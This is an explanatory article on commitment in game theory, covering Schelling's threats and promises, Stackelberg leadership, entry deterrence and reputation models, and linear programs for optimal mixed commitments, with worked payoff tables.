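# Commitment in Games: Credibility, Stackelberg Leadership and AI Agents

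## What is a commitment, and how can giving up options help a player?

In game theory, a commitment is a binding restriction that a player places on its own future choices before the other players make theirs. A buyer commits by signing a contract with a heavy penalty clause, and a firm commits by investing in a plant it cannot resell. Such a restriction cannot help someone who decides alone and has no weakness of will, since that person could ignore any option they do not want. In a game, each player's result also depends on what the others do, and the others respond to the options the player still has. Giving up an option can therefore help a player by changing the others' choices in its favor.

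The American economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of the field, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, put it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Most game theorists of the 1950s studied what groups of players could achieve by acting together, and assumed that the members could hold one another to a deal. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the later turn towards individual incentives partly to Schelling. John Harsanyi and Reinhard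 Selten, who led that turn, credited him as the first to point out how much depends on whether a player can commit firmly.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

The normal form of a game lists the players, each player's strategies, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. A two-player game can be written as a table. In an example from Myerson, two people decide at the same time whether to approach each other in a friendly or aggressive way. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and each cell shows player 1's payoff first.

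| | Friendly | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If player 2 is friendly, player 1 does best by being friendly too, earning 50 instead of 40. If player 2 is aggressive, player 1 does best by being aggressive, earning 20 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. This game has one equilibrium in which both players are friendly and another in which both are aggressive, and the second is worse for both.

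Players can also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each player is friendly with probability 2/3. Friendliness against such an opponent earns an average of 50 × 2/3, or about 33.3, and aggression earns the same average, 40 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3. Neither player can therefore gain by changing the odds.

If player 1 could bind itself to being friendly, and player 2 could see this before choosing, player 2 would do best by being friendly too, and both would get 50. Here the commitment only steers the players to one of the equilibria the game already had, but a commitment can do more than that.

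### Gaining by binding oneself to the worse action

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a two-by-two game that textbooks often use for this purpose.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When the players move simultaneously, U gives player 1 one unit more than D whatever player 2 does. Player 1 gets 1 instead of 0 if player 2 chooses L, and 3 instead of 2 if player 2 chooses R, so U strictly dominates D. Player 2 can work this out, expects U, and chooses L to get 1 instead of 0. The only equilibrium is U and L, and each player gets 1.

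Now suppose player 1 commits to an action before player 2 moves, and player 2 can see the commitment. Committing to U changes nothing, because player 2 still plays L. If player 1 commits to D, player 2 gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it picks R. Player 1 then gets 2, doubling its payoff by committing to an action that was worse in every column of the table. The outcome, D and R, is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

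The gain comes entirely from player 2's changed response. Whichever action player 1 takes, it does much better if player 2 chooses R rather than L, and committing to D makes R worth choosing. Once player 2 has settled on R, though, player 1 would like to switch back to U and get 3, one unit more than D gives. An announcement therefore achieves nothing here. Conitzer notes that if player 1 merely says "I will play D", it can still gain a unit by backing out, whichever column player 2 chooses. Player 2 foresees this and plays L.

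The table does not show the order of moves or what each player knows when it acts. The extensive form shows both. It sets the game out as a tree, with a branching point for every decision and payoffs at the tips. In the commitment version of this game, player 1 moves first and chooses U or D. Player 2 sees that choice and then picks L or R. Backward induction solves such a tree by starting with the last decisions. Player 2 would answer U with L, for payoffs of 1 and 1, and D with R, for payoffs of 2 and 1. Player 1 anticipates both replies and chooses D.

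A player in player 1's position is called the leader, and the player who observes and responds is called the follower. According to Conitzer, the commitment must be absolute, so that the leader cannot backtrack, and the follower must see it before moving. The best strategy for the leader to commit to is called the Stackelberg strategy. It may be mixed. In this game, committing to play D with a well-chosen probability earns the leader more than 2, though showing this takes a separate calculation.

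Committing to a single action can be a disadvantage. For example, two children each lay down a penny, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever child has to show a coin first loses. Leading helps only when the leader wants the follower to know what action is coming.

### Two firms and one market

The terms "leader" and "Stackelberg strategy" come from economics. In the standard example, two firms choose how much to produce. Suppose the market price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing.

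If the rival makes *q* units, a firm that makes *x* earns *x*(12 − *x* − *q*). That profit is largest at *x* = (12 − *q*)/2, which is the firm's best response. When both firms choose at once, each firm's output must be a best response to the other's. If the outputs are equal, *x* = (12 − *x*)/2, so each firm makes 4 units. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician who first analysed it.

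In the version that the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934, one firm fixes its output first and the other sees it. If the leader produces *x*, the follower still produces (12 − *x*)/2. The leader can therefore predict that the price will be 12 − *x* − (12 − *x*)/2 = (12 − *x*)/2 and that its own profit will be *x*(12 − *x*)/2, which is highest at *x* = 6. The follower then produces 3 and the price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

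| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous choice (Cournot)** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **Commitment by one firm (Stackelberg)** | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

The leader faces the same temptation as player 1 in Conitzer's game. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader's own best output would be 4.5, for a profit of 20.25. If the leader could still cut back, it would, and a follower that expected this would produce more than 3. Merely announcing an output of 6 units is therefore not credible. The leader can make it credible by producing the goods in advance or by having a plant that is ruinous to run below full capacity.

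In Conitzer's game, player 2 gets 1 with or without the commitment, but in the game between the two firms, the leader's commitment cuts the follower's profit from 16 to 9. The leader gains only 2, so the firms' combined profit falls from 32 to 27. Customers benefit, since they get 9 units at a price of 3 instead of 8 at a price of 4. The follower might try to protect itself by warning that it will make 4 units whatever the leader does. But once the leader has produced 6, the follower would earn 8 by making 4 units and 9 by making 3, so the leader can disregard the warning unless the follower found a way to bind itself first. Depending on the game's payoffs, the power to commit may benefit everyone, as it did for the two people deciding whether to be friendly, or it may benefit one player at the other's expense.

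### Commitments, threats and promises

The leader in these games binds itself to one course of action, whatever the other player does. Other commitments are conditional. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) sorted commitments into a few kinds of "moves" that a player can make before or during a game, and its terms are still used.

An unconditional commitment fixes a player's action. In Schelling's analysis, it is equivalent to moving first, even for a player who physically acts last. In one of his examples, two players called Column and Row each choose between two actions, and Column chooses first. If both follow their interests, Column picks the option that gives Column 5 and Row 2. Suppose that before Column chooses, Row attaches a penalty of 5 to one of its own actions, which is enough to make Row take the other action whatever Column does. Column's original choice would now give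 Column only 1, while the alternative would give it 2. Column therefore takes the alternative, and Row gets 5 without incurring the penalty.

This example illustrates Schelling's general definition of a strategic move, which is to reduce some of one's own payoffs "visibly and irreversibly". Under this definition, a large enough ordinary table can represent the whole game, including the option to commit. In this example, Row then has 12 complete plans and Column has 8, and crossing out inferior plans in the resulting 96-cell table leads to the same answer. Schelling thought the exercise instructive but of limited use, because the finished table no longer shows the timing, lines of communication and means of enforcement that made the tactic possible.

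A threat fixes how a player will respond if the other player does a certain thing, whereas an unconditional commitment fixes an action. The threatener would prefer not to carry out the response when the time came, so the threat needs a commitment behind it. Schelling separates this from a warning, which needs no commitment because it only tells the other player what one would want to do anyway. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, because he would have every reason to call them, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat.

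A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other player welcomes. Schelling admits that threats and promises are hard to distinguish, and suggests that a promise is better defined as a commitment that the other player can enforce or release at will. In practice, threats and promises are often made together. In Schelling's game below, Column again moves first, and Row's payoff is listed first in each cell.

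| | I | II |
|---|---|---|
| **i** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **ii** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without a commitment, Row would answer I with i and II with ii, so Column picks I and gets 5 to Row's 2. Threatening to answer I with ii is not enough to move Column to II. Column would get 1 from I but 0 from II, because Row would still answer II with ii. Row must also promise to answer II with i, which gives Row one unit less than ii would. Column then gets 4 from II and only 1 from I, so it chooses II, and Row gets 4 instead of 2. Schelling compares this to hunting for spies, where relentless pursuit alone will not bring a spy in and the authorities must also offer immunity to those who come forward.

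Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had taken the opposite view in the 1950s. A target who believes the threat compares its own payoff from giving in with its own payoff from refusing, and the threatener's losses don't affect either payoff. For example, a driver may get his way by threatening to smash an old car with his new one. Schelling concedes that if there is some chance the target will misjudge the situation and defy the threat, a player who would suffer badly from carrying it out has reason not to make it.

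### What a commitment needs in order to work

Schelling's best-known illustration comes from the earlier essay. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows the true figure, so the buyer gains nothing by claiming he can't pay more. The buyer instead makes an enforceable, recorded bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the papers, and the seller can then either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

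The buyer's position rests on three conditions, and the example fails if any one of them does.

The commitment has to be irrevocable. Schelling points out that the seller could undo the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, while threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party would collect nothing from a sale at that price, so it has every reason to accept. A contract of this kind shifts the bargaining to the third party, and it holds only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons to refuse. Bets with a large number of people would be harder to undo. The penalty for breaking a commitment must also be large enough. In one of Schelling's examples, it has to be at least 3 to make one player's threat persuasive and at least 4 for the other's. If the law allowed only a single penalty between 3 and 4, only the first player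 could make a persuasive threat.

The other side also has to observe the commitment. A restriction that nobody sees leaves the other player's expectations where they were, and the player who accepted it has given up flexibility for nothing. Observation here means evidence. A telephone caller can say that he has signed a cheque, but he cannot show the signature over the line. This is Schelling's reason for treating talk and moves as different things. A move changes the game, through a cost, a risk or a lost option, and other players can read something from it. Mere words leave every option open. (He counts an enforceable promise as a move, even if its form is a spoken sentence.)

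Finally, the other player has to understand the commitment. A threat of mutual destruction does not deter an adversary who cannot understand it, and twenty hostages cannot talk a gunman into surrender if he does not speak their language. A potential target can exploit this by being visibly unreachable, since the other side may not make a threat it knows will not get through. But if the other side has already committed itself, being unreachable only ensures that both suffer the consequences.

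When all the conditions hold, the committed player has nothing left to decide. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance", which means the last moment when one of the parties could still have prevented a collision. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to yield. But both drivers can use this tactic, and if each does so before noticing the other, neither can prevent the crash.

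### Where an unconditional commitment is useless

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most studied game of all, each of two players either cooperates or defects.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection strictly dominates cooperation. A player gets 5 rather than 3 by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

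Player 1 cannot gain by committing to a fixed action in this game, because player 2's best response is always to defect. If player 1 commits to cooperating, player 2 would get 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it defects and player 1 gets 0 instead of 1. If player 1 commits to defecting, player 2 also defects and both get 1, the same as without commitment. In Conitzer's game, the leader profited because player 2's best response to D differed from its best response to U.

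Committing to a reaction could change the outcome. Suppose that player 1 moves first, and that player 2 can bind itself in advance to cooperate if player 1 does and to defect otherwise. Player 1 now gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and player 2 keeps its word and also gets 3. Player 2 has given up the option of defecting against a cooperator to get 5, but it loses nothing by doing so, because player 1 would not have cooperated without the promise.

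Schelling analysed a game of the same structure, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and also concluded that when the players move in turn, the second mover must be able to make a promise that depends on what the first has done. In a variant where Column gets 0 instead of 2 for exploiting a cooperator, an unconditional promise from Row is enough, because Column has nothing to gain from abusing it. With the original payoffs and simultaneous choice, both players must make promises, each tying its own action to the other's before either has acted.

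## When should a threat or promise be believed?

A threat or promise can change another player's choice only if that player expects the speaker to keep it. But keeping it usually means giving something up when the time comes. Game theorists often study this problem with a small model in which one firm considers challenging another firm's monopoly.

### An empty threat in the entry game

An entrant decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent has to itself. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war. In the table below, the entrant picks the row, and its payoff is listed first. The incumbent picks the column, which is its plan for what to do if the entrant enters.

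| | Accommodate any entry | Fight any entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. The entrant would lose 1 by entering against that plan, and the incumbent has no reason to change the plan, because the incumbent gets 2 whether it plans to fight or accommodate when the entrant stays out.

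Backward induction removes the second equilibrium. Once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant foresees this and enters.

The economist Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a general requirement in 1965. A subgame is a decision point together with everything that can follow it, provided the players know they have reached that point. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A threat is credible if it meets this requirement. The entry game's two subgames are the whole game and the incumbent's decision after entry. Fighting is not a best response in the second, so the threat to fight is not credible, even though no fight would ever take place.

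### Why announcing the threat does not help

Suppose the incumbent can first send the entrant a message, such as "I will fight." If the message binds no one and does not change any payoffs, it is cheap talk. The incumbent therefore still accommodates after sending it. The entrant also learns nothing from the message, because an incumbent that does not intend to fight would send the same one.

Cheap talk can still help players whose interests coincide. A driver who says "I'll keep to the left" on a narrow road wants to do so if the other driver believes it, and has no reason to say it without planning to do it. The friendly-or-aggressive game in the previous section is a harder case. A player who says "friendly" would want to keep its word if believed, but a player planning to be aggressive would also say "friendly", since aggression earns 40 against a friendly partner and only 20 against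 an aggressive one.

A commitment takes away an option or alters a payoff, so the other player does not have to trust anyone's word.

### Removing the option, or changing its payoff

The incumbent could sign a contract with its customers that obliges it to undercut any newcomer. If the contract is unbreakable, the incumbent can no longer accommodate entry. The entrant would get −1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it stays out. The incumbent therefore signs, because it gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

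But an entrant might come in anyway, perhaps because it never heard of the contract, and the incumbent would then have to fight and get 0 instead of 1. If this happens with probability *e*, a signed contract gives the incumbent 2(1 − *e*) on average, so signing is worthwhile only if *e* is below one half.

The incumbent can also make fighting entry more attractive while leaving itself free to accommodate. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, which became a journal article in 1980, analysed how an established firm's investment before entry can influence what a rival expects to happen afterwards. The University of Ferrara's teaching slides on the model, also titled *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, divide a firm's costs into a fixed cost, a cost per unit of capacity and a cost per unit of output. The incumbent can pay for capacity in advance, after which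 using it is cheap.

The market from the previous section, where the price is 12 minus total output, illustrates the mechanism. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 3, production adds no other cost, and the entrant has a fixed cost of 4.5. If neither firm has invested in advance, each makes 3 units after entry and sells them at a price of 6. The incumbent earns 9. The entrant earns 9 minus its fixed cost, or 4.5, so it enters.

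Suppose the incumbent has already paid for 5 units of capacity. Using that capacity costs nothing more, so the incumbent would make all 5 units if the entrant came in. The entrant's best response would be to make 2 units, which would bring the price to 5. It would earn 4 before its fixed cost and lose 0.5 after it, so it stays out. The incumbent then sells 5 units at a price of 7 and earns 20 after paying for the capacity. A monopolist facing no threat of entry would earn 20.25, so keeping the entrant out costs the incumbent 0.25.

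The threat depends on the incumbent being unable to recover the money it spent on capacity. If it could resell capacity for 3 a unit, each unit it used would again cost 3, and its best response to the entrant's 2 units would be 3.5 rather than 5.

Adding capacity deters entry only up to a point. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to keep rivals out. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, credits Dixit with showing that this result came from an equilibrium that was not subgame-perfect. If the entrant's fixed cost in the example were only 3, an output of 5 units would no longer keep it out. An output of 7 would, but only if the entrant expected the incumbent to produce that much. With capacity for 7, the incumbent would take in 25 by making 5 units against the entrant's 2, and only 21 by making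 7. The last two units of capacity would therefore stay idle after entry and would not deter the entrant.

That conclusion depends on how the firms compete after entry, and in the example they choose quantities. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Deneckere and Faith, 2000) lets them compete on price instead and finds that the incumbent may hold idle capacity when it deters entry.

### The chain-store paradox

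An incumbent that faces many challengers might make its threat believable by fighting an early one to discourage the rest. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) showed that this idea is surprisingly hard to reconcile with subgame perfection. In its game, a chain has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential entrant in each. The entrants decide in turn, and each sees everything that happened before. Selten's payoffs have the same order as those in the entry game above, so this example uses the same numbers.

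If every entrant comes in and the chain always accommodates, it earns 20. If it instead plans to fight in the first 17 towns and accommodate in the last three, it earns 37 when the plan deters the first 17 entrants. It still earns 21 if eight of those 17 enter anyway and it fights a price war with each.

Backward induction rules the plan out. In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates and the entrant comes in, whatever happened earlier. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore cannot change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain accommodates in the nineteenth too. The same argument applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 entrants come in and the chain never fights.

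Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behavior and game-theoretic reasoning, and concluded that explaining human behavior seemed to need a theory of limited rationality. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a longer chain of 1,000 entrants. If the first 100 have entered and been fought, entrant 101 must decide whether to trust backward induction, which still predicts accommodation even though that prediction has just failed 100 times in a row.

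Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the chain-store paradox to the assumption of common knowledge: everyone knows that accommodation is the incumbent's best response to entry, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An entrant certain of this cannot learn anything from seeing the incumbent fight. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had already suggested dropping the equilibrium approach for such games and letting each player assign its own probabilities to later moves. The solution that became standard keeps the equilibrium approach but lets entrants be uncertain about the incumbent.

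### A small chance that the incumbent always fights

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), the entrants are unsure of the incumbent's payoffs. A weak incumbent has the ordinary payoffs and would rather accommodate if only one town were at stake, while a strong incumbent prefers to fight. The incumbent's reputation is the probability entrants assign to its being strong. Accommodating once reduces that probability to zero, because a strong incumbent never accommodates.

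In one of their examples, the entrants start with a 10% belief that the incumbent is strong, and each enters only if it expects a fight with probability less than one half. The entry game has the same threshold, because an entrant that expects a fight with probability *f* gets (1 − *f*) − *f* = 1 − 2*f* by entering. Their main case also requires that the incumbent gain more from deterring one entrant than it loses from one fight. In the entry game the gain and the loss are both exactly 1, so we assume that an uncontested town is worth slightly more than 2. Their formulas then give the following pattern.

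| Towns left, including this one | Belief that the incumbent is strong | Probability of a fight after entry | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | Stay out |
| 4 | 10% | 80% | Stay out |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | Enter |
| 2, after a fight | 25% | 50% | Indifferent |
| 1, if the previous entrant stayed out | 25% | 25% | Enter |

With five or more towns left, even a weak incumbent would certainly fight an entrant, because losing its reputation would cost it more in later towns than it would save by not fighting now. Entrants know this and stay away, so the incumbent never has to fight at this stage.

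With three towns left, a weak incumbent fights one time in three. If it always fought, entrants would learn nothing from a fight, their belief that the incumbent is strong would stay at 10%, and the next entrant would come in anyway. If it always accommodated, a fight would prove that the incumbent was strong, so a weak one would want to fight too. When it fights one time in three, a fight raises the belief from 10% to 25%, which leaves the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. That entrant then stays out just often enough to make the fight worth its cost.

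Even if entrants initially see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is not weak, they stay out whenever more than ten towns remain. In a chain of 1,000 towns, a weak incumbent would therefore keep almost all of them to itself, but it would keep none if entrants were certain from the start that it was weak.

Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion with a different model, in which entrants cannot rule out that the incumbent follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every time. They suggest several reasons for this doubt. The firm may be playing a larger game that outsiders cannot see, may already have bound itself to fight, or may not reason like a game theorist.

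They also show that the threat of a fight can deter entrants who know the incumbent's payoffs, as long as those payoffs are not common knowledge. In one example, a fight costs the incumbent 0.2 and a market with no entrant is worth 1 to it. The first of two entrants knows that the incumbent would lose by fighting in its market. The incumbent knows this, but thinks there is an even chance that the second entrant is unsure of the incumbent's payoffs. Fighting the first entrant would cost 0.2 and give an even chance of keeping the second out, which is worth 0.5 on average. The incumbent would therefore fight, so the first entrant stays out despite knowing the incumbent's payoffs.

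### How many challengers does a reputation have to face?

These models have a last town. If entrants instead keep coming forever, the threat to fight can be credible even when everyone knows the incumbent's payoffs. Suppose each entrant stays out as long as the incumbent has never accommodated, and enters once it has. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight the incumbent puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Accommodating an entrant gives the incumbent 1 in every period from now on, totalling 1/(1 − δ). Fighting gives it 0 now and 2 in every later period, totalling 2δ/(1 − δ). Fighting is at least as good if δ is at least one half.

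But the same endless game has another subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every entrant comes in and the incumbent never fights. Milgrom and Roberts point out that there can be uncountably many more equilibria, so the theory predicts very little.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found that a little doubt about a player's type sharply narrows the range of equilibrium payoffs. In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after observing all previous play. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is a type that always plays its Stackelberg strategy, restricted here to a single action. As an ordinary long-lived player becomes more patient, the lower bound on its payoff across all Nash equilibria approaches what it would get if it could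 commit to that strategy.

Suppose entrants start with a 1% belief that the incumbent is committed to fighting, and each enters only if it puts the overall probability of a fight at one half or less. If the incumbent fights every time, at most six opponents can enter. A committed incumbent always fights, so by Bayes' rule the belief that it is committed, after a fight, equals the previous belief divided by the probability the entrant gave to a fight. Dividing by one half or less at least doubles the belief. Six fights therefore raise it from 1% to at least 64%, and a seventh doubling would take it past 100%.

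In general, with a prior μ and a critical belief *q*, the number of entries cannot exceed ln μ / ln *q*. Here the bound is ln 0.01 / ln 0.5, or about 6.6, so there can be at most six entries. They need not be consecutive, and the belief in the committed type need not come close to certainty. As Wolitzky notes, the opponents only have to become convinced that the player will keep taking the action, for whatever reason.

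In the worst case for the incumbent, all the fights come at the start. It then gets 0 in each of the first six periods and 2 in every later period, a discounted average of 2δ⁶ per period. The table shows this guaranteed average for several priors and discount factors.

| Prior belief in the committed type | Most entries possible | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
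| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

An incumbent can get at least 1 per period by always accommodating, so a guarantee of less than 1 adds nothing. A very patient incumbent gets close to 2, even if the entrants think there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it is committed to fighting. An ordinary incumbent could secure this much by fighting every time, so its equilibrium strategy must give it at least as much, even if it doesn't always fight.

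### Where reputation stops working

Patience matters because an incumbent takes the loss from a fight before it gains from deterring later entrants. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak incumbent gives in at the first entry if its discount factor is low enough. With the payoffs of the entry game, the cutoff is one half. The relationship also has to last. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games that players' actions can end permanently, and points out that the expected length of such a game may be much shorter than the number of tests the bound allows. An incumbent that may have to fight six entrants gains little from fighting if it expects to be out of business after three.

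Each opponent must also be able to see what happened to the earlier ones. If the entrant in one town never hears about the others, every town is a separate entry game and the incumbent accommodates. Opponents must also consider the right kind of commitment possible, which in this example is a commitment to fight entry. Wolitzky observes that a small chance of an incumbent that always accommodates would change nothing.

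An opponent who plays only once has no reason to do anything except respond to the action it expects now. A long-lived opponent may hold back because it suspects, for example, that the other player will repeat the same action only until the opponent responds as desired, and will then turn against it. No amount of consistent play can dispel that suspicion, because the opponent never sees what would happen if it responded that way.

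Two equally patient players who both want a reputation can do even worse. When their aims conflict, as in Kreps and Wilson's version with doubt on both sides, the result resembles a price war in which each firm waits for the other to give in. Players can do badly even when they want the same outcome. Wolitzky also describes a result by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas for a game in which both players get 1 if they both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise. Each player might be committed to that action. If the chance of commitment is small and the players are patient, there is an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing.

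### A successful promise has to be paid

A promise, like a threat, can be empty. Suppose a customer decides whether to pay a seller in advance, and the seller then decides whether to deliver the goods. Without a sale, both get 0. If the seller delivers, both get 1. If it doesn't, it gets 2 and the customer gets −1. Once paid, the seller does better by not delivering, so the customer doesn't buy. The seller can fix this by posting a bond that it forfeits if it fails to deliver. If the bond is larger than 1, delivering becomes the seller's best choice, so the customer buys and the seller earns 1 instead of 0.

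The incumbent in the entry game has to fight only if its threat fails to keep the entrant out, whereas the seller has to deliver when its promise succeeds in bringing the customer in. Making a credible threat harsher therefore adds to the incumbent's losses only if the threat fails, while making a promise more generous adds to the seller's expenses when the promise succeeds.

Reputations for carrying out threats and for keeping promises develop differently. An entrant who doubts a threat enters and finds out whether the incumbent will fight, whereas a customer who doubts a promise stays away, so nobody learns whether the seller would have delivered. If customers give the seller a 1% chance of being committed to honesty, there is a Nash equilibrium in which no one ever buys and that belief never changes. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying for games in which players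 do not move simultaneously, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer.

A promiser can earn a reputation when the other side sees evidence whether or not it trusts the promiser. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) uses a standard game of this kind. In every period, a firm chooses high or low effort while a new customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

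| | Expensive product | Cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single period, the firm does better with low effort whatever the customer buys, so the customer buys the cheap product and both get 1. A firm committed to high effort would get 2, but it would have to give up an extra 1 in every period, because it could always get 3 by choosing low effort when the customer trusts it. The incumbent in the entry game faces no such temptation while its threat keeps entrants out.

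Later customers in this game see only a good or bad public report on each period. Suppose high effort produces a good report 80% of the time and low effort 40%. If everyone knows that the firm is ordinary, its equilibrium payoff is at most 1.5 by Vong's formula, because even an honest firm gets some bad reports and customers have to punish it for them. If customers instead see a small chance that the firm is committed to high effort, a patient firm's payoff rises close to 2, provided that they know how often a committed firm gets good reports.

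Vong shows that a slight mistake on that point can eliminate the gain. If customers think a committed firm would get good reports 81% of the time, a patient firm again earns at most 1.5. No mixture of high and low effort can produce good reports more than 80% of the time, so the firm cannot generate the record that customers associate with commitment. But an ordinary firm can still build a reputation if the committed type works hard only three-quarters of the time, which produces good reports 70% of the time, and customers expect 71%. The ordinary firm can match that 71% by working hard 77.5% of the time.

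## What is the best strategy to commit to, and how much does it gain?

In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the leader increases its payoff from 1 to 2 by committing to D, an action that is worse for it than the alternative whatever the follower does. It can increase its payoff further by committing to play each action with a certain probability instead of committing to a single action.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
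| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the leader commits to playing U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51. The follower knows these probabilities but must choose before seeing the leader's action. It gets 1 from R when the leader plays D and 1 from L when the leader plays U, so R gives it 0.51 on average and L gives it 0.49. The follower therefore chooses R, and the leader earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. If the leader plays U with probability 0.499, it earns 2.499, and its average payoff approaches 2.5 as the probability of U rises toward 0.5.

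The leader's extra gain leaves the follower worse off. The follower gets only about 0.5 here, compared with 1 if the leader commits to D outright or if nobody commits. The leader does best by making D just likely enough that R is the follower's better reply, because any further weight on D lowers the leader's payoff without changing the follower's choice.

### Showing the odds but not the draw

The leader could instead use the same odds to decide which action to commit to, and then show the follower the result. Conitzer stresses that this is not a mixed commitment. If the draw produces U, the follower answers with L and the leader gets 1. If it produces D, the follower answers with R and the leader gets 2. The average is 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.51, and no lottery over the two commitments can average more than 2. The leader gets 2.49 only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the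 outcome when choosing.

Mixed commitments are hard to draw as a game tree because a leader that can choose any probability has infinitely many first moves. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages makes the tree finite, but a leader with ten actions still has about 4.3 trillion mixed strategies. In 2006, Conitzer and the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm published a method that finds the exact optimal commitment without building the tree.

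### One linear program for each reply

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The method takes each of the follower's actions in turn and asks how much the leader could earn if it had to make that action a best response. Call the follower's action *b\**, let *p(a)* be the probability that the leader plays action *a*, and let *u₁* and *u₂* be the leader's and the follower's payoffs. The program is then:

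- maximize Σ *p(a)* *u₁(a, b\*)*, the leader's average payoff when the follower replies with *b\**;
- subject to Σ *p(a)* *u₂(a, b\*)* ≥ Σ *p(a)* *u₂(a, b)* for every follower action *b*, so that no other reply is better for the follower;
- with every *p(a)* at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

Each sum runs over the leader's actions. If no mixture makes *b\** a best response, that program has no solution and the leader ignores it. The leader's highest payoff across the remaining programs is the Stackelberg payoff.

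In Conitzer's game, let *p* be the probability that the leader plays U. The follower gets *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so there are two short problems to solve, one for each follower action.

| Reply the leader wants | Condition on *p* | Leader's payoff | Best *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | *p* ≥ 1/2 | *p* | 1 | 1 |
| **R** | *p* ≤ 1/2 | 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* | 1/2 | 2.5 |

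The leader's best commitment is therefore to even odds, provided that the follower picks R when both replies are equally good.

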